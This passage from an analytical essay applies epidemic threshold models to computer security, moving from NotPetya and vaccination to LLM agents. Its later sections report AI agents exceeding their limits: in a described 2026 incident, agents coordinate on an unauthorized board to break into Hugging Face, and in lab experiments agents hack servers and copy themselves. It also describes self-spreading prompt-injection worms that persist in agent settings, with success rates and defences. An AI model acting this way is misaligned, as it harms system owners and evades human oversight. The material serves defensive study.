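where xᵢ is the contribution of person i and X is the amount available to the whole group.

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this to computer systems, whose reliability often depends on many programmers and administrators. He illustrates three cases with a city's defences. If the strength of a wall depends on the combined work of its builders, total effort matters. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, the weakest link matters. If the city has several walls and only the highest one counts, the best shot matters.

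Herd immunity with even mixing is close to a total-effort case, because R depends on the average protection of all hosts. WannaCry's kill switch was a best-shot case, because one researcher protected nearly everyone by registering a domain.

Varian finds that adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, if the people differ in how burdensome they find the work. A larger group is more likely to include someone who finds protection very burdensome, and in a weakest-link system that person sets the level for everybody. If all the members are identical, group size doesn't affect the reliability of a weakest-link system.

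People who work in computer security often say that a defender has to close every opening because an attacker needs only one. Microsoft (2017) similarly warned on the day of the NotPetya attack that a single infected machine was enough to affect a network.

### One network, two calculations

In a network of 1,000 machines, each with a 99% chance of being protected, about ten will be unprotected. The chance that all 1,000 are protected is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so an attacker who can search the whole network is almost certain to find a way in. To reduce the chance of having any unprotected machines to 5%, each machine would need a 99.995% chance of being protected.

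Now suppose the attacker uses a worm with an R0 of 10, and protected machines are completely immune. R is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the average outbreak reaches 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1 machines. The herd immunity threshold for this worm is only 90%, so the network is well above it.

How much a small outbreak makes up for a near-certain breach depends on whether the harm grows with each infected machine. If each infected machine costs $10,000 to restore, the average outbreak costs about $11,000, which the owners may be willing to accept. But if every machine holds a copy of a customer database whose theft would cost $10 million, the first infection does nearly all the harm and a low R hardly helps.

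The chance of at least one opening also depends on the size of the network. It is 63% with 100 machines and 99.996% with 1,000. R is 0.1 in both networks, as long as each infected machine attacks the same number of others. Weakest-link reasoning therefore implies that large networks are nearly impossible to secure, while the threshold formula gives them the same coverage target as small ones.

### How NotPetya spread

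NotPetya entered company networks through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian company that made tax accounting software and regularly sent its customers updates. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), attackers took control of several of the company's systems and hid a backdoor in an update released on 22 June 2017. They triggered the attack five days later. Microsoft found evidence that the software's updater had started some of the infections.

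Patching Windows didn't close this route, because the malicious code arrived inside software that customers already trusted. Customers who installed its updates promptly may even have been more exposed. The supplier was also a hub, like those that matter so much for email viruses, since one compromised company could infect many others at once. Herd immunity doesn't reduce the number of introductions, so if 1,000 companies install a malicious update, all 1,000 have an infected machine even if R is 0.1.

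Once inside a network, NotPetya could spread through flaws in Windows file sharing, including the one WannaCry had used. Microsoft had released a patch for them 15 weeks earlier. NotPetya also collected login details from infected machines and used them to copy itself to other machines, as an administrator might install a program remotely. The patch did not prevent this. People often used accounts with administrator rights and stayed logged in to several machines, so login details taken from one machine could give access to many others.

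The Danish shipping company Maersk is the best-known example. A server in its Ukrainian office downloaded the malicious update on 22 June. An administrator logged in to it on 26 June, which allowed NotPetya to steal the administrator's credentials. When the attack began the next day, the program spread through Maersk's networks in seven minutes and disabled the company's computer systems worldwide within about an hour. Idaho National Laboratory reports that Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Seventeen port terminals had trouble operating cranes and gates, and restoring the company's global applications took 13 days.

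Maersk's former technology chief put the company's cost at $350 million, only $30 million of it for recovery. Estimates of the worldwide damage are around $10 billion. Counts of infected machines are much less reliable. Microsoft initially reported more than 12,500 in Ukraine, and Idaho National Laboratory attributes 75% of reported infections to Ukrainian organizations. By these figures, the worldwide total would be about 17,000, yet Maersk alone replaced almost three times as many computers. Microsoft's early count included only machines on which it had observed NotPetya, so it probably missed most infections.

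NotPetya also harmed companies it never infected. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread from the companies directly hit to their customers, amplifying the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. A few infected hosts can therefore do a great deal of damage if many others depend on them.

Maersk's case shows that an infection in one office could disable a global company. It is weaker evidence about patching, because NotPetya used both Windows flaws and stolen credentials, and we can't tell from the final damage how much each contributed. NotPetya spread through the networks its victims were connected to, not freely across the internet, so a poorly patched company with no link to an infected network could escape. One weak machine could endanger its own company's network and sometimes those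 of connected partners.

### When a patch depends on the neighbours

Stolen credentials mean that a patched machine is only partly protected. Let s be its remaining susceptibility, relative to an unpatched machine, and let c again be coverage, the fraction of machines with the patch. Then

R = R0[(1 − c) + cs].

This is the formula for imperfect protection with E = 1 − s, where s is the fraction of susceptibility that patched machines keep. Once s reaches 1/R0, even patching every machine is not enough. For a worm with an R0 of 10, that happens when patched machines keep 10% of their susceptibility.

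| Share of machines patched | R if s = 0 | R if s = 5% | R if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A fixed value of s describes a weak vaccine reasonably well, but NotPetya was unusual because s could change during the outbreak. For a patched machine, s was close to zero until the program stole useful credentials. Once it had an administrator's credentials, s was close to 1 on every machine that accepted them. Each machine's protection therefore depended on which credentials its neighbours had stored and whether any of those neighbours became infected.

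This can make an apparently safe network very vulnerable. In the earlier example, the network had 1,000 machines and R was 0.1. If 5% of those machines hold the login details of an administrator whose account works everywhere, an outbreak has about a 5.5% chance of reaching one of them before it dies out. Outbreaks still usually end after one or two machines, but any that obtains the login details infects all 1,000. The average outbreak rises from 1.1 machines to about 56. With 20 introductions a year, there is a 68% chance that at least one infects the whole network.

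Owners could patch the last ten machines. That would stop infections that exploit the flaw, but not one that arrives through a trusted supplier. They could also keep administrators' login details off ordinary machines. If only 0.5% of machines held them, the chance that an outbreak takes over the network would fall to about 0.6%.

A third option is to limit how many machines each account can open. Suppose an administrator's account works on only 50 machines, and 1% of machines store another administrator's login details. Each stolen account then leads to 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 more, so one theft leads to an average of two stolen accounts, including the first, and about 100 infected machines. If 5% of machines store such details, each stolen account leads to 2.5 more, and the program can spread through the network.

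Limiting accounts therefore restores a threshold, though it applies to stolen accounts instead of machines. Partial protection can work again if each stolen account leads, on average, to fewer than one other. Consistent with this, Microsoft urged customers after the attack to secure their most powerful accounts and protect stored credentials, as well as install the patch.

### Free-riding near the threshold

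When the herd immunity threshold is below 100%, some members of a population can go unprotected, and each may prefer to be one of them. Bauch and Earn argue in *Vaccination and the theory of games* (2004) that self-interest can prevent a population from eradicating a disease, because when enough other people are immune, even a tiny risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk of infection.

Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas (2024), in *Simple economics of vaccination*, set out a version of the model in which the disease circulates permanently and coverage c stays constant. An unvaccinated person's lifetime chance of infection is then

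1 − 1/[R0(1 − c)].

Let k be the cost of vaccination as a fraction of the cost of catching the disease, including any perceived risk. If the vaccine is perfect and nobody penalizes people for refusing it, people will keep getting vaccinated until the chance of infection falls to k. Coverage then settles at

c = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − k)],

which is below the herd immunity threshold whenever k is greater than zero.

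With an R0 of 10 and a k of 10%, coverage settles at 88.9%, just short of the 90% threshold, so the disease keeps circulating. If k rises to 90% or more, nobody gets vaccinated. For an R0 of 2, the same scare would lower coverage from 44% to zero, a smaller drop than for the more contagious disease. Bauch and Earn likewise conclude that scares tend to reduce uptake more for diseases such as measles and whooping cough, and that coverage is difficult to restore afterwards, even if perceived risk falls a lot.

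In the model, people are identical, know their chance of infection and consider only how the choice affects themselves. The varied reasons for missed vaccinations in the American measles outbreaks suggest that real decisions are less uniform. Free-riding may explain part of the gap in coverage, but a low vaccination rate isn't by itself evidence of it.

Lim and Zhang (2020), in *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, report a more hopeful result from a laboratory game in which volunteers chose whether to pay for vaccination. The threat of an epidemic was enough to make them reach herd immunity voluntarily. However, laboratory players face a clear and immediate penalty, while a parent may live for years in a country with very little measles. In Villota-Miranda and Rodríguez-Ibeas's model, payments can raise uptake to the threshold when voluntary vaccination falls short, but information campaigns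 or restrictions alone may not.

Free-riding should be less tempting when every contribution is essential, because anyone who holds back also spoils the result for themselves. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory. As they expected, people contributed most reliably in the weakest-link game and free-rode most in the best-shot game.

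In Varian's model of weakest-link systems, everyone has reason to match the effort of the member who benefits least from reliability relative to its cost, because doing more gains them nothing. A small software supplier could be that member if its customers would lose far more in an attack than it would. Varian recommends a negligence rule for these systems, under which a court sets a standard of care and makes anyone who falls below it pay for the resulting losses. Making one party pay regardless of how careful it had been would generally not lead everyone to take enough care.

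### Eradication as a weakest-link game

Disease eradication combines the two kinds of reasoning. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, starts from the usual threshold of 1 − 1/R0 within each country. Partial coverage is enough to eliminate the disease there. But if people mostly mix within their own countries, global eradication requires every country to reach the threshold:

min(c₁, c₂, …, c_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R0,

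where each c is one country's coverage. Ninety-nine successful countries can't compensate for a hundredth where the disease persists.

Countries may manage this by coordinating. If each would gain from eliminating the disease once the others have done so, an assurance that everyone will take part can be enough. Barrett shows that the last infected country doesn't always gain. Suppose that elimination would cost that country $100 million and save it $80 million, while the rest of the world would save $1 billion because it could stop vaccinating. The last country would lose $20 million. Its incentive also weakens as others eliminate the disease, because fewer infections arrive from abroad. The other countries would have to pay it or enforce an agreement.

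The smallpox eradication programme came closer to failing for lack of money than its final success suggests. The WHO's members approved its initial budget by only two votes, and over its first seven years cash donations from all countries totalled less than $200,000 a year. Barrett estimated that the benefits of eradication were about 90 times its costs.

Barrett (2007) later put the ratio above 400 to 1 in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* and concluded that, in theory, smallpox should not have been vulnerable to free-riding. But some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate it, so success depended on help from others, who were slow to provide the money. The weakest link was a country that couldn't do more, and a better incentive would not have supplied vaccine, staff and transport.

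### A test for which reasoning applies

Which kind of reasoning fits a case depends on what would happen if one host stayed open while all the others became better protected. The threshold formula is the better guide if the total harm would fall toward the harm from losing that one host, and weakest-link reasoning is better if the harm would stay high however well the others were protected.

The threshold formula applies to measles in a well-vaccinated town, where an unvaccinated child can still catch the disease but the infection is unlikely to spread much further. In a company where one administrator's account opens every machine, patching 999 machines out of 1,000 doesn't protect them if the last one holds that account's login details. Weakest-link reasoning applies there until the company restricts the account. It also applies to the theft of a secret, even if nothing replicates, because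 a second copy of the secret adds little to the harm.

The result also depends on the defenders' goal. Measles circulating in one country doesn't make vaccinated people elsewhere ill, so the threshold is a good guide for keeping cases low. But eradication is impossible while measles circulates anywhere, so other countries have to keep vaccinating. New variants can make even controlling a disease partly a weakest-link problem. *COVID-19 Activities* (2023) argues this for Covid-19, since a strain that emerges where the virus is spreading freely may evade immunity in other countries.

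The test should count the harm the open host could do at full capacity. A computing provider that rented out ten thousand machines without checking its customers would be a single opening, but all ten thousand would remain available even if every other provider were protected.

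## Self-spreading prompts among language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which an AI model reads messages, web pages and files and acts on them, for example by sending email or running commands. A self-spreading prompt is text or an image that makes an agent misbehave and pass the same content on to other agents. In epidemiological terms, the agent is the host, and it becomes infected by reading the prompt.

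NotPetya could enter a patched machine using login details stolen from a neighbour. A self-spreading prompt normally gains no such access. Each agent that receives it may or may not follow it, and an agent that resists doesn't become easier to infect when its neighbours are infected. This fits the threshold formula, but one message can reach thousands of agents at once, and many of them run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

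### Agents that chat in pairs

Agent Smith, a 2024 paper by Gu and colleagues, was an early large-scale demonstration of a self-spreading prompt. In each round of the simulation, agents met in random pairs. One agent in each pair picked an image from its own collection and asked the other about it, and the other kept a copy. The researchers planted one altered image that made agents produce harmful output and that agents tended to pick again. The image spread to almost all the agents in simulations of up to a million.

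An infected agent asks questions in only half the rounds, and each question reaches one partner, so the number of infected agents can grow by at most 50% a round. At that rate, the number grows a thousandfold in about 17 rounds and a millionfold in about 34, so even a large population can be infected quickly.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, restate the model behind the simulation. Let β be the chance that an infected agent passes the image to the partner it questions, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round, for instance because newer images push the altered one out of its collection. An infected agent causes β/2 new infections per round at first and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so

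R0 = β/(2γ).

The infection dies out if the transmission rate β is less than twice the recovery rate γ. Otherwise the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which equals 1 − 1/R0. If β is 80% and γ is 10%, R0 is 4 and the infected share settles at 75%. Defenders could stop the spread by making more than 75% of agents immune, or by raising the recovery rate above 40% a round.

### When everyone reads the same forum

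Fan-out is the number of agents that read what one agent writes. It is at most one per round in Agent Smith, but many systems let an agent write to a whole group. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a study of AI agents that trade shares, use a simple rule for such channels:

R = kp,

where k is the fan-out and p is the probability that a reader both follows the message and passes it on.

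Wang and Saxena take their values for p from tests of ordinary prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model in one test, and 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests didn't measure whether agents relayed the instructions, so Wang and Saxena treat these rates as upper reference points. At 10.7%, R passes 1 when a message has ten readers, and at 29.6%, when it has four. An outbreak with R just above 1 often dies out. With ten readers and a p of 10.7%, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak. With twenty readers, the chance is 85%.

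In StockAgent, one of the audited trading systems, every agent's forum post goes to all the other agents. Fan-out is therefore N − 1, where N is the number of agents, so R grows with the population even if no agent becomes easier to fool.

| Agents on the forum | R if p = 10.7% | Share that must be immune |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.07 | 7% |
| 101 | 10.7 | 91% |
| 1,001 | 107 | 99.1% |
| 10,001 | 1,070 | 99.9% |

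In every row, R falls below 1 only when a post has at most nine unprotected readers, because nine is the largest whole number below 1/p. If everyone on a forum reads every post, this limit is the same whether the forum has a hundred members or a million, and it is close to the limit of zero that weakest-link reasoning would give. With measles, a town ten times larger can safely have ten times as many people without immunity, because each patient still meets about the same number of people.

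If no agents are fully immune, any fixed level of partial resistance eventually fails if the forum keeps growing. To keep R below 1, p must be under 1% on a forum of 101 agents and under 0.01% on a forum of 10,001.

However, agents on a large forum may not read everything. If 10,000 agents each write one post a day and read 50, the average post has 50 readers. At a p of 10.7%, R is then about 5.4 and the threshold is 81%. The threshold stays the same however many more agents join, unless the forum shows everybody the same popular posts, which would then act as hubs. Wang and Saxena recommend capping how many agents one message can reach, which resembles the proposed limit on how many addresses a machine can scan. Moderators would also have to delete infectious posts, because a post can keep infecting readers after its author has recovered.

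### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured relaying by testing a self-spreading prompt on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and connect to their files and chat accounts. They ran the experiments on an isolated network. The OpenClaw project counted more than 40,000 active copies of the assistant in April 2026.

AgentWorm spreads from one agent to another through chat. If the attack works, the targeted agent saves the attacker's instructions in its own settings, carries them out whenever it restarts, and sends the worm to other agents it talks to. The worm can spread through a link to a web page, a recommended add-on, or the text of the message itself.

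The researchers ran 2,250 trials across five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent kept the instructions, ran the harmful command after a restart and passed the worm on. That happened in 63% of trials. The infected agent could try up to three times, which raised the success rate. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 54% after the first attempt to 78% after all three.

Infected agents did not recover by themselves. In 90 further trials, the instructions always remained after five restarts, so removal depends on people or outside software. The worm sometimes deteriorated as it spread. Out of a possible five steps, chains averaged 4.1 when it travelled as a link and 4.8 when it travelled as an add-on. When each model had to write the text out again, the wording became vaguer and chains averaged 3.0 steps.

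Zhang and colleagues then modelled an epidemic among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent meets five others per "interaction cycle" and that owners clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. A cleaned agent can catch the worm again.

| Model | Trials that met all three criteria | Trials in which the agent passed the worm on | Modelled R0 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 95% | 32 | 97% |
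| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 89% | 31 | 97% |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 63% | 26 | 96% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 64% | 26 | 96% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 55% | 21 | 95% |

Only the success rates in this table were measured. Multiplying them by the five assumed contacts gives 2.0 to 4.2 new infections per cycle. The higher R0 of 21 to 32 comes from assuming that an infected agent keeps spreading the worm for about 20 cycles. If owners cleaned half of the infected agents per cycle, the same model would give an R0 of 1.6 to 2.4 and a threshold of 37–58%. The paper doesn't say how long a cycle lasts, so it's hard to judge which assumption is more realistic.

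Even with 5% cleaning, the range may be too low or too high. Zhang and colleagues convert the cycles into a continuous growth curve, which shrinks large values. Multiplying 2.0 to 4.2 infections per cycle by 20 cycles, as for Code Red, gives an R0 of 40 to 84 and a threshold of 98–99%. The success rates also count only attacks in which the harmful command ran, though a prompt can spread without that. In the model, however, agents get new contacts every cycle. An agent that always talked to the same five others could infect no more than five, so 80% coverage would be enough. Zhang and colleagues also expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice a strange request.

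The experiments show that the worm can spread from agent to agent without help. The estimate that 95–97% of OpenClaw agents would need protection is less certain, because plausible changes to the assumptions put the threshold anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

### Defences that stop harm but not spread

Zhang and colleagues tested several defences on four of the models, so we can estimate how much each defence reduces transmission (its efficacy, E).

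Many owners add written warnings to their agent's settings. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. The most specific warnings, which told the agent never to change its own settings because another party told it to, lowered the rate to 37%. If agents that still catch the worm spread it as before, the effectiveness E of these specific warnings is about 43%. Even if every agent had them, they would then stop the worm only if R0 were below about 1.8.

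Restricting which commands an agent may run kept the harmful command from ever running, so the success rate, the study's main measure, fell to zero. But the share of agents that passed the worm on fell only from 76% to 70%, so E was about 8%. The agents that still passed it on were silent carriers, like people whose vaccine prevents illness but not transmission.

A sandbox, which confines the agent's actions to a temporary environment and then discards any changes, reduced infection and relaying to zero. E was therefore 100% in the tests, although a flaw in the sandbox could lower it. OpenClaw includes this option, but it is off by default, and Zhang and colleagues found it switched on in none of the 82 public configuration files they could analyse. Private installations may be better protected, but their coverage would have to be much higher to approach the modelled threshold.

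### Cures that spread

A defender may control only a few agents in a large system. Protecting 4 agents out of 128 with an ordinary vaccine would reduce R by about 3%. Cowpox has a much larger effect with the same four agents because they release a cure that spreads.

The protected agents inspect what they receive. When one detects the harmful image, it produces a harmless counterpart that other agents are more likely to pick and pass on. This cure also spreads by being copied, so it competes with the harmful image. Wu and colleagues show that, in their model, the cure wins if it converts infected agents faster than the harmful image converts cured ones.

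Cowpox protected four of the 128 agents in a simulation of the Agent Smith attack. By round 50, at most about 3% of agents were infected, compared with 94–99% without Cowpox. The detector missed 12.5% of harmful cases on a single reading, but the protected agents usually encountered the harmful image again, so detection didn't have to be very accurate.

But the cure arrived late. Infections first peaked at 55–78% of agents, and by round 32, 84–92% had been infected at some point. With 16 protected agents, the peak fell to about 40%. A late cure may be acceptable if infected agents only produce offensive text, but it doesn't undo the damage if they leak passwords or send payments.

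Cowpox also relies on almost the same mechanism as the attack, so agents that became better at ignoring unsolicited content might ignore the cure as well. An attacker can study the cure, but when Wu and colleagues released a new image designed to beat it, the second wave of infections was much smaller than the first. They acknowledge that the cure can make the agents' conversations monotonous and that they tested it in only one environment.

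In *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026), each agent instead checks itself for infection. Before chatting with others, it privately simulates conversations between several invented personas. A healthy agent picks varied images for them, while an infected one keeps picking the same image. If the results are too uniform, the agent deletes its newest image or searches its collection, half at a time, for the harmful one.

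With 128 agents, four of them infected at the start, no more than seven (5.47%) ever showed signs of infection. In the same tests, Cowpox often let nearly every agent catch the infection at some point. The attack spread faster here than in the original Cowpox experiments, which gave the cure less time to catch up. Without any defence, it had reached about 60% of agents by round 8, whereas Wu and colleagues recorded 37–69% by round 16.

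The newer defence is more effective because it acts before the agent passes anything on, but every agent has to run it. The seven infections are therefore evidence of how well it works at full coverage and don't show how many agents could safely go without it. The defence also depends on infected agents behaving alike, so it might miss a prompt that made them misbehave in different ways. Both defences were tested mainly on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model far less capable than those in current agents.

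### One model, many agents

Owners had to install the patch for Code Red machine by machine. Many agents send their requests to a model that one company runs, so that company can change how they all behave at once. Of the 15 published trading designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 use models from the GPT-4 family.

Suppose that 80% of agents use one model, that fan-out is 10 and that p is 30% for every agent, so R is 3. If the provider makes its model immune to the prompt, R falls to 0.6 and the spread stops, even though the other 20% of agents are as vulnerable as before. If someone instead finds a prompt that always works on that model, R rises from 3 to 8.6.

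If the agents were divided equally among five models, the same fix would lower R only to 2.4, and the same discovery would raise it only to 4.4. Variety limits the effect of any single flaw or fix. Concentrating agents on one model is better only if the provider can respond before an outbreak has run its course.

Such fixes are rarely complete. Wang and Saxena point out that these prompts exploit an agent's ability to follow instructions, which also makes it useful. They cite research in which attackers who adapted to their target defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. A model update is therefore more likely to lower p than to reduce it to zero, and an agent running on a downloaded copy of the model doesn't receive the update automatically.

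Different models can be vulnerable to the same prompt. AgentWorm's add-on route worked on all five models, with success rates from 53% to 91%. An adapted version also spread on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant, in 57% of trials. Hermes has a security scanner that blocked the original version every time but missed the adapted one.

Agents with a shared weakness can fail together even when nothing spreads between them. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which a fake news report reached most trading agents directly. With 400 agents, the market crashed in every run because the agents all sold within four minutes. No agent passed the report on, so R was zero and herd immunity could not have helped. The chance of a crash depended on how many agents reacted. When the agents were based on DeepSeek's model, 100 of them caused a crash in 2% of runs and 200 caused one in 92%.

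Agents' responses to some false reports depended heavily on which model they used. In a replay of a 2013 tweet from a hacked news account, agents using the DeepSeek and Gemini models sold their shares in at least 96% of decisions. Those using GPT-5.6 Luna almost always held theirs, usually noting that the report needed confirmation.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had separate tasks but exchanged information on an unauthorized message board. An investigation by the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

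Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose an epidemic explanation for incidents of this kind. One agent comes up with a forbidden strategy on its own, others read about it and adopt it, and some later correct themselves. Here the replicator is a plan, and no outside attacker has to write it. Even if each agent is unlikely to originate the plan, it can be likely that some agent in a large group will. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of originating it, the chance that at least one did would be 70%.

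The Tencent group tested the second step in 20 scenarios. Four AI systems caused harm in 0–5% of cases when they worked on a normal task, but in 40–95% when they took over work in which a previous agent had already started doing something prohibited. They were also more likely to continue such work than to obey a direct request for the same harmful act.

These figures make contagion plausible at Hugging Face. If each agent had acted independently and at most 5% had gone wrong, no more than about 60 of 1,200 agents would have attacked. But the 5% figure comes from other tasks and possibly other models. If OpenAI's agents all faced a task very hard to complete honestly, a much larger share might have chosen the same shortcut without encouragement. OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies on difficult tasks, which is compatible with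 a common cause.

It is also unclear how the agents found the board. Wu and colleagues suggest that a hidden connection between the agents' environments may have carried its location, but they also consider shared task materials, independent discovery and information on the public web. They showed that such a connection is possible in other systems. In the default set-up of mini-SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents, one supposedly separate environment could read data from another. But the researchers supplied the address, so this doesn't show that an agent would have found the connection on its own.

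The volume of messages suggests that the agents influenced one another, but the totals don't show how many of the 700 would have joined anyway. A better test would compare agents that had read about the plan with agents that hadn't, using the same model and task for both groups. If the plan spread by contagion, the agents that had read about it should join far more often, and the number of attackers should grow faster as more agents post about the attack. If all the agents were instead responding to a common cause, both groups should join at similar rates.

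Which defence would have worked depends on whether the plan spread through the board. If the agents would have attacked independently, closing the board might have made them less coordinated but would not have reduced their number much, so OpenAI would have had to change the model or the task. If the plan spread through the board, closing the board early could have prevented most of the participation. Making the agents more resistant would probably not have been enough on its own, because if all 1,200 agents read every post, R exceeds 1 as soon as each reader has more than about a 0.08% chance of adopting the plan and passing it on.

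## AI agents that break into machines and copy themselves

A self-spreading prompt can only infect agents that are already running. An AI agent could also spread as a computer worm does, by breaking into other machines and installing itself. To make a working copy, it would have to transfer or download both its model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) and the software that lets the model run commands. The copy could then attack more machines.

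The Code Red worm could break into a machine through only one flaw, which its author had chosen in advance. An AI agent can inspect each machine for weaknesses, so patching any single flaw may do little to stop it.

Three groups tested parts of this process in 2026. None varied the share of protected machines, so none measured a herd immunity threshold. But their results give some idea of the success rates and speeds that determine R.

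### Making a working copy

Earlier experiments gave the agent access to the machine it was meant to copy itself to. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research made the agent break in first. Its target was a server running a web application with one easily exploited flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, obtain login details, install an AI model on the server and get it running.

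Success rates rose quickly from one generation of models to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Both installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), instead of copying themselves, because Anthropic keeps their weights on its own servers. Qwen3.5-122B broke in and copied itself in 19% of runs, and the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, also open-weight, did so in 33%.

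These figures exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers the 19% to 7%. But refusals are a weak defence, because rewording the task could get around them and anyone with the weights can train them away.

If a copy tries each suitable server once, R is the success rate multiplied by the number of servers it attacks before someone shuts it down. For R to exceed 1, each copy must attack more than three servers at a 33% success rate, or more than five at 19%. When Air and colleagues tested copies of Qwen3.5-122B against new targets, the success rate fell to 9% for the second step and 6% for the third. At 6%, each copy would have to attack more than 16 servers. The copies still broke into their targets more than 90% of the time. They mostly failed while installing the next copy, a problem that better software might fix.

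In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. The demonstration is good evidence that copies can make further copies.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that AI agents could break into machines and copy themselves on the open internet. The researchers built the targets, left them undefended and told the agent where to find them. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less impressive results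 in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

### Spreading through a network

In June 2026, a group led from the University of Toronto tested how a worm spreads through a whole network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). They built an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated household and industrial devices, and planted at least one weakness on each. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on a single attacking machine and left it alone for seven days.

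On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 hosts and left a running copy on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The worm used an ordinary open-weight model that fits on one GPU, the type of processor that usually runs AI models. The researchers did not train the model for hacking, but they built elaborate software around it that broke each attack into stages and supplied relevant technical information.

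Over the 15 runs, the worm made 954 attempts to take over a host. It gained full control in 36% of them and left a running copy in 32%. Guan and colleagues report a 44% success rate, which covers only the 785 attempts in which the worm had identified the right weakness. Most of the failures in those attempts came from faulty attack code, so better models would probably succeed more often.

When a copy of the worm failed to break into a host, it or another copy could try again, so the success rate per host was much higher than the rate per attempt. One host ran Marimo, a programming tool with a serious flaw that became public in April 2026. The worm broke into that host in 13 of 27 attempts, or 48%. If it took over the host at most once per run, it succeeded in 13 of the 15 runs, or 87%.

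Retries raise R most when each host can reach only a limited number of others. A host that can reach ten others and succeeds in 32% of attempts infects 3.2 of them if it tries each once, which puts the threshold at 69%. If it makes five independent attempts on each, it infects about 8.5, and the threshold rises to 88%. Retries matter less when there are plenty of new targets, because the worm could spend the same time attacking a new host.

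Retries also reduce the efficacy (E) of any protection that makes an attack harder but not impossible. Suppose a protection cuts the success rate from 32% to 10% per attempt. Against a worm that tries once, E is 69%. A worm that makes ten independent attempts gets into 98% of unprotected hosts and 65% of protected ones, so E is only 33%. Retries don't help a worm get through a hole that has been completely closed. Defenders can also limit retries by blocking any machine they catch attacking another.

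The Toronto results don't give a value for R0. The number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly, then slowed as only difficult hosts remained. If every copy had made new copies at a steady rate, the number would have grown exponentially at first. One possible reason for the linear growth is that the copies in each run shared a pool of GPUs that could handle only about ten requests at a time, so additional copies added little computing power.

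The network was also unusually easy to attack. It had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no staff trying to remove the worm. Every host was vulnerable, whereas a worm in a real network would spend time on hosts it couldn't enter. If only one host in ten were vulnerable and the worm spent as long on each secure host as on each vulnerable one, it would spread at a tenth of the speed.

Every host could also reach every other host, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. If the network had been split into four sealed segments of about eight hosts each, a worm that took over 62% of one segment would have reached five hosts instead of 20. To find a threshold, the researchers would have to rerun the experiment with different shares of secure hosts and different cleaning times, and see at which values outbreaks start to die out.

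Some hosts had no exploitable weakness of their own, and the worm got into them only with passwords stolen from other hosts. Its copies shared these passwords with one another, so in part of the network, as in the NotPetya attack, one infected machine could be used to break into protected ones.

### Finding somewhere to run

Code Red could run on any machine it infected, but an AI agent needs a machine powerful enough to run its model. The Toronto worm's model required a GPU with 80 GB of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with enough memory. But according to Air and colleagues, few of the servers that an attacker can reach from the internet have one.

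The Toronto worm could still infect machines without a GPU, such as cameras. A copy on one of these machines sent its requests to a machine that could run the model, which extended the worm's reach but added no computing power. To keep growing, a worm of this kind has to infect new GPU machines, so the R that matters most is the number of new GPU machines that each infected GPU machine leads to.

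Five of the 33 hosts stood for GPU machines. In a separate test, the worm got its model running on such a machine in 69% of 32 attempts. Suppose each GPU machine supports the infection of ten other hosts before its owner cleans it. R for GPU machines is then

10 × 5/33 × 0.69,

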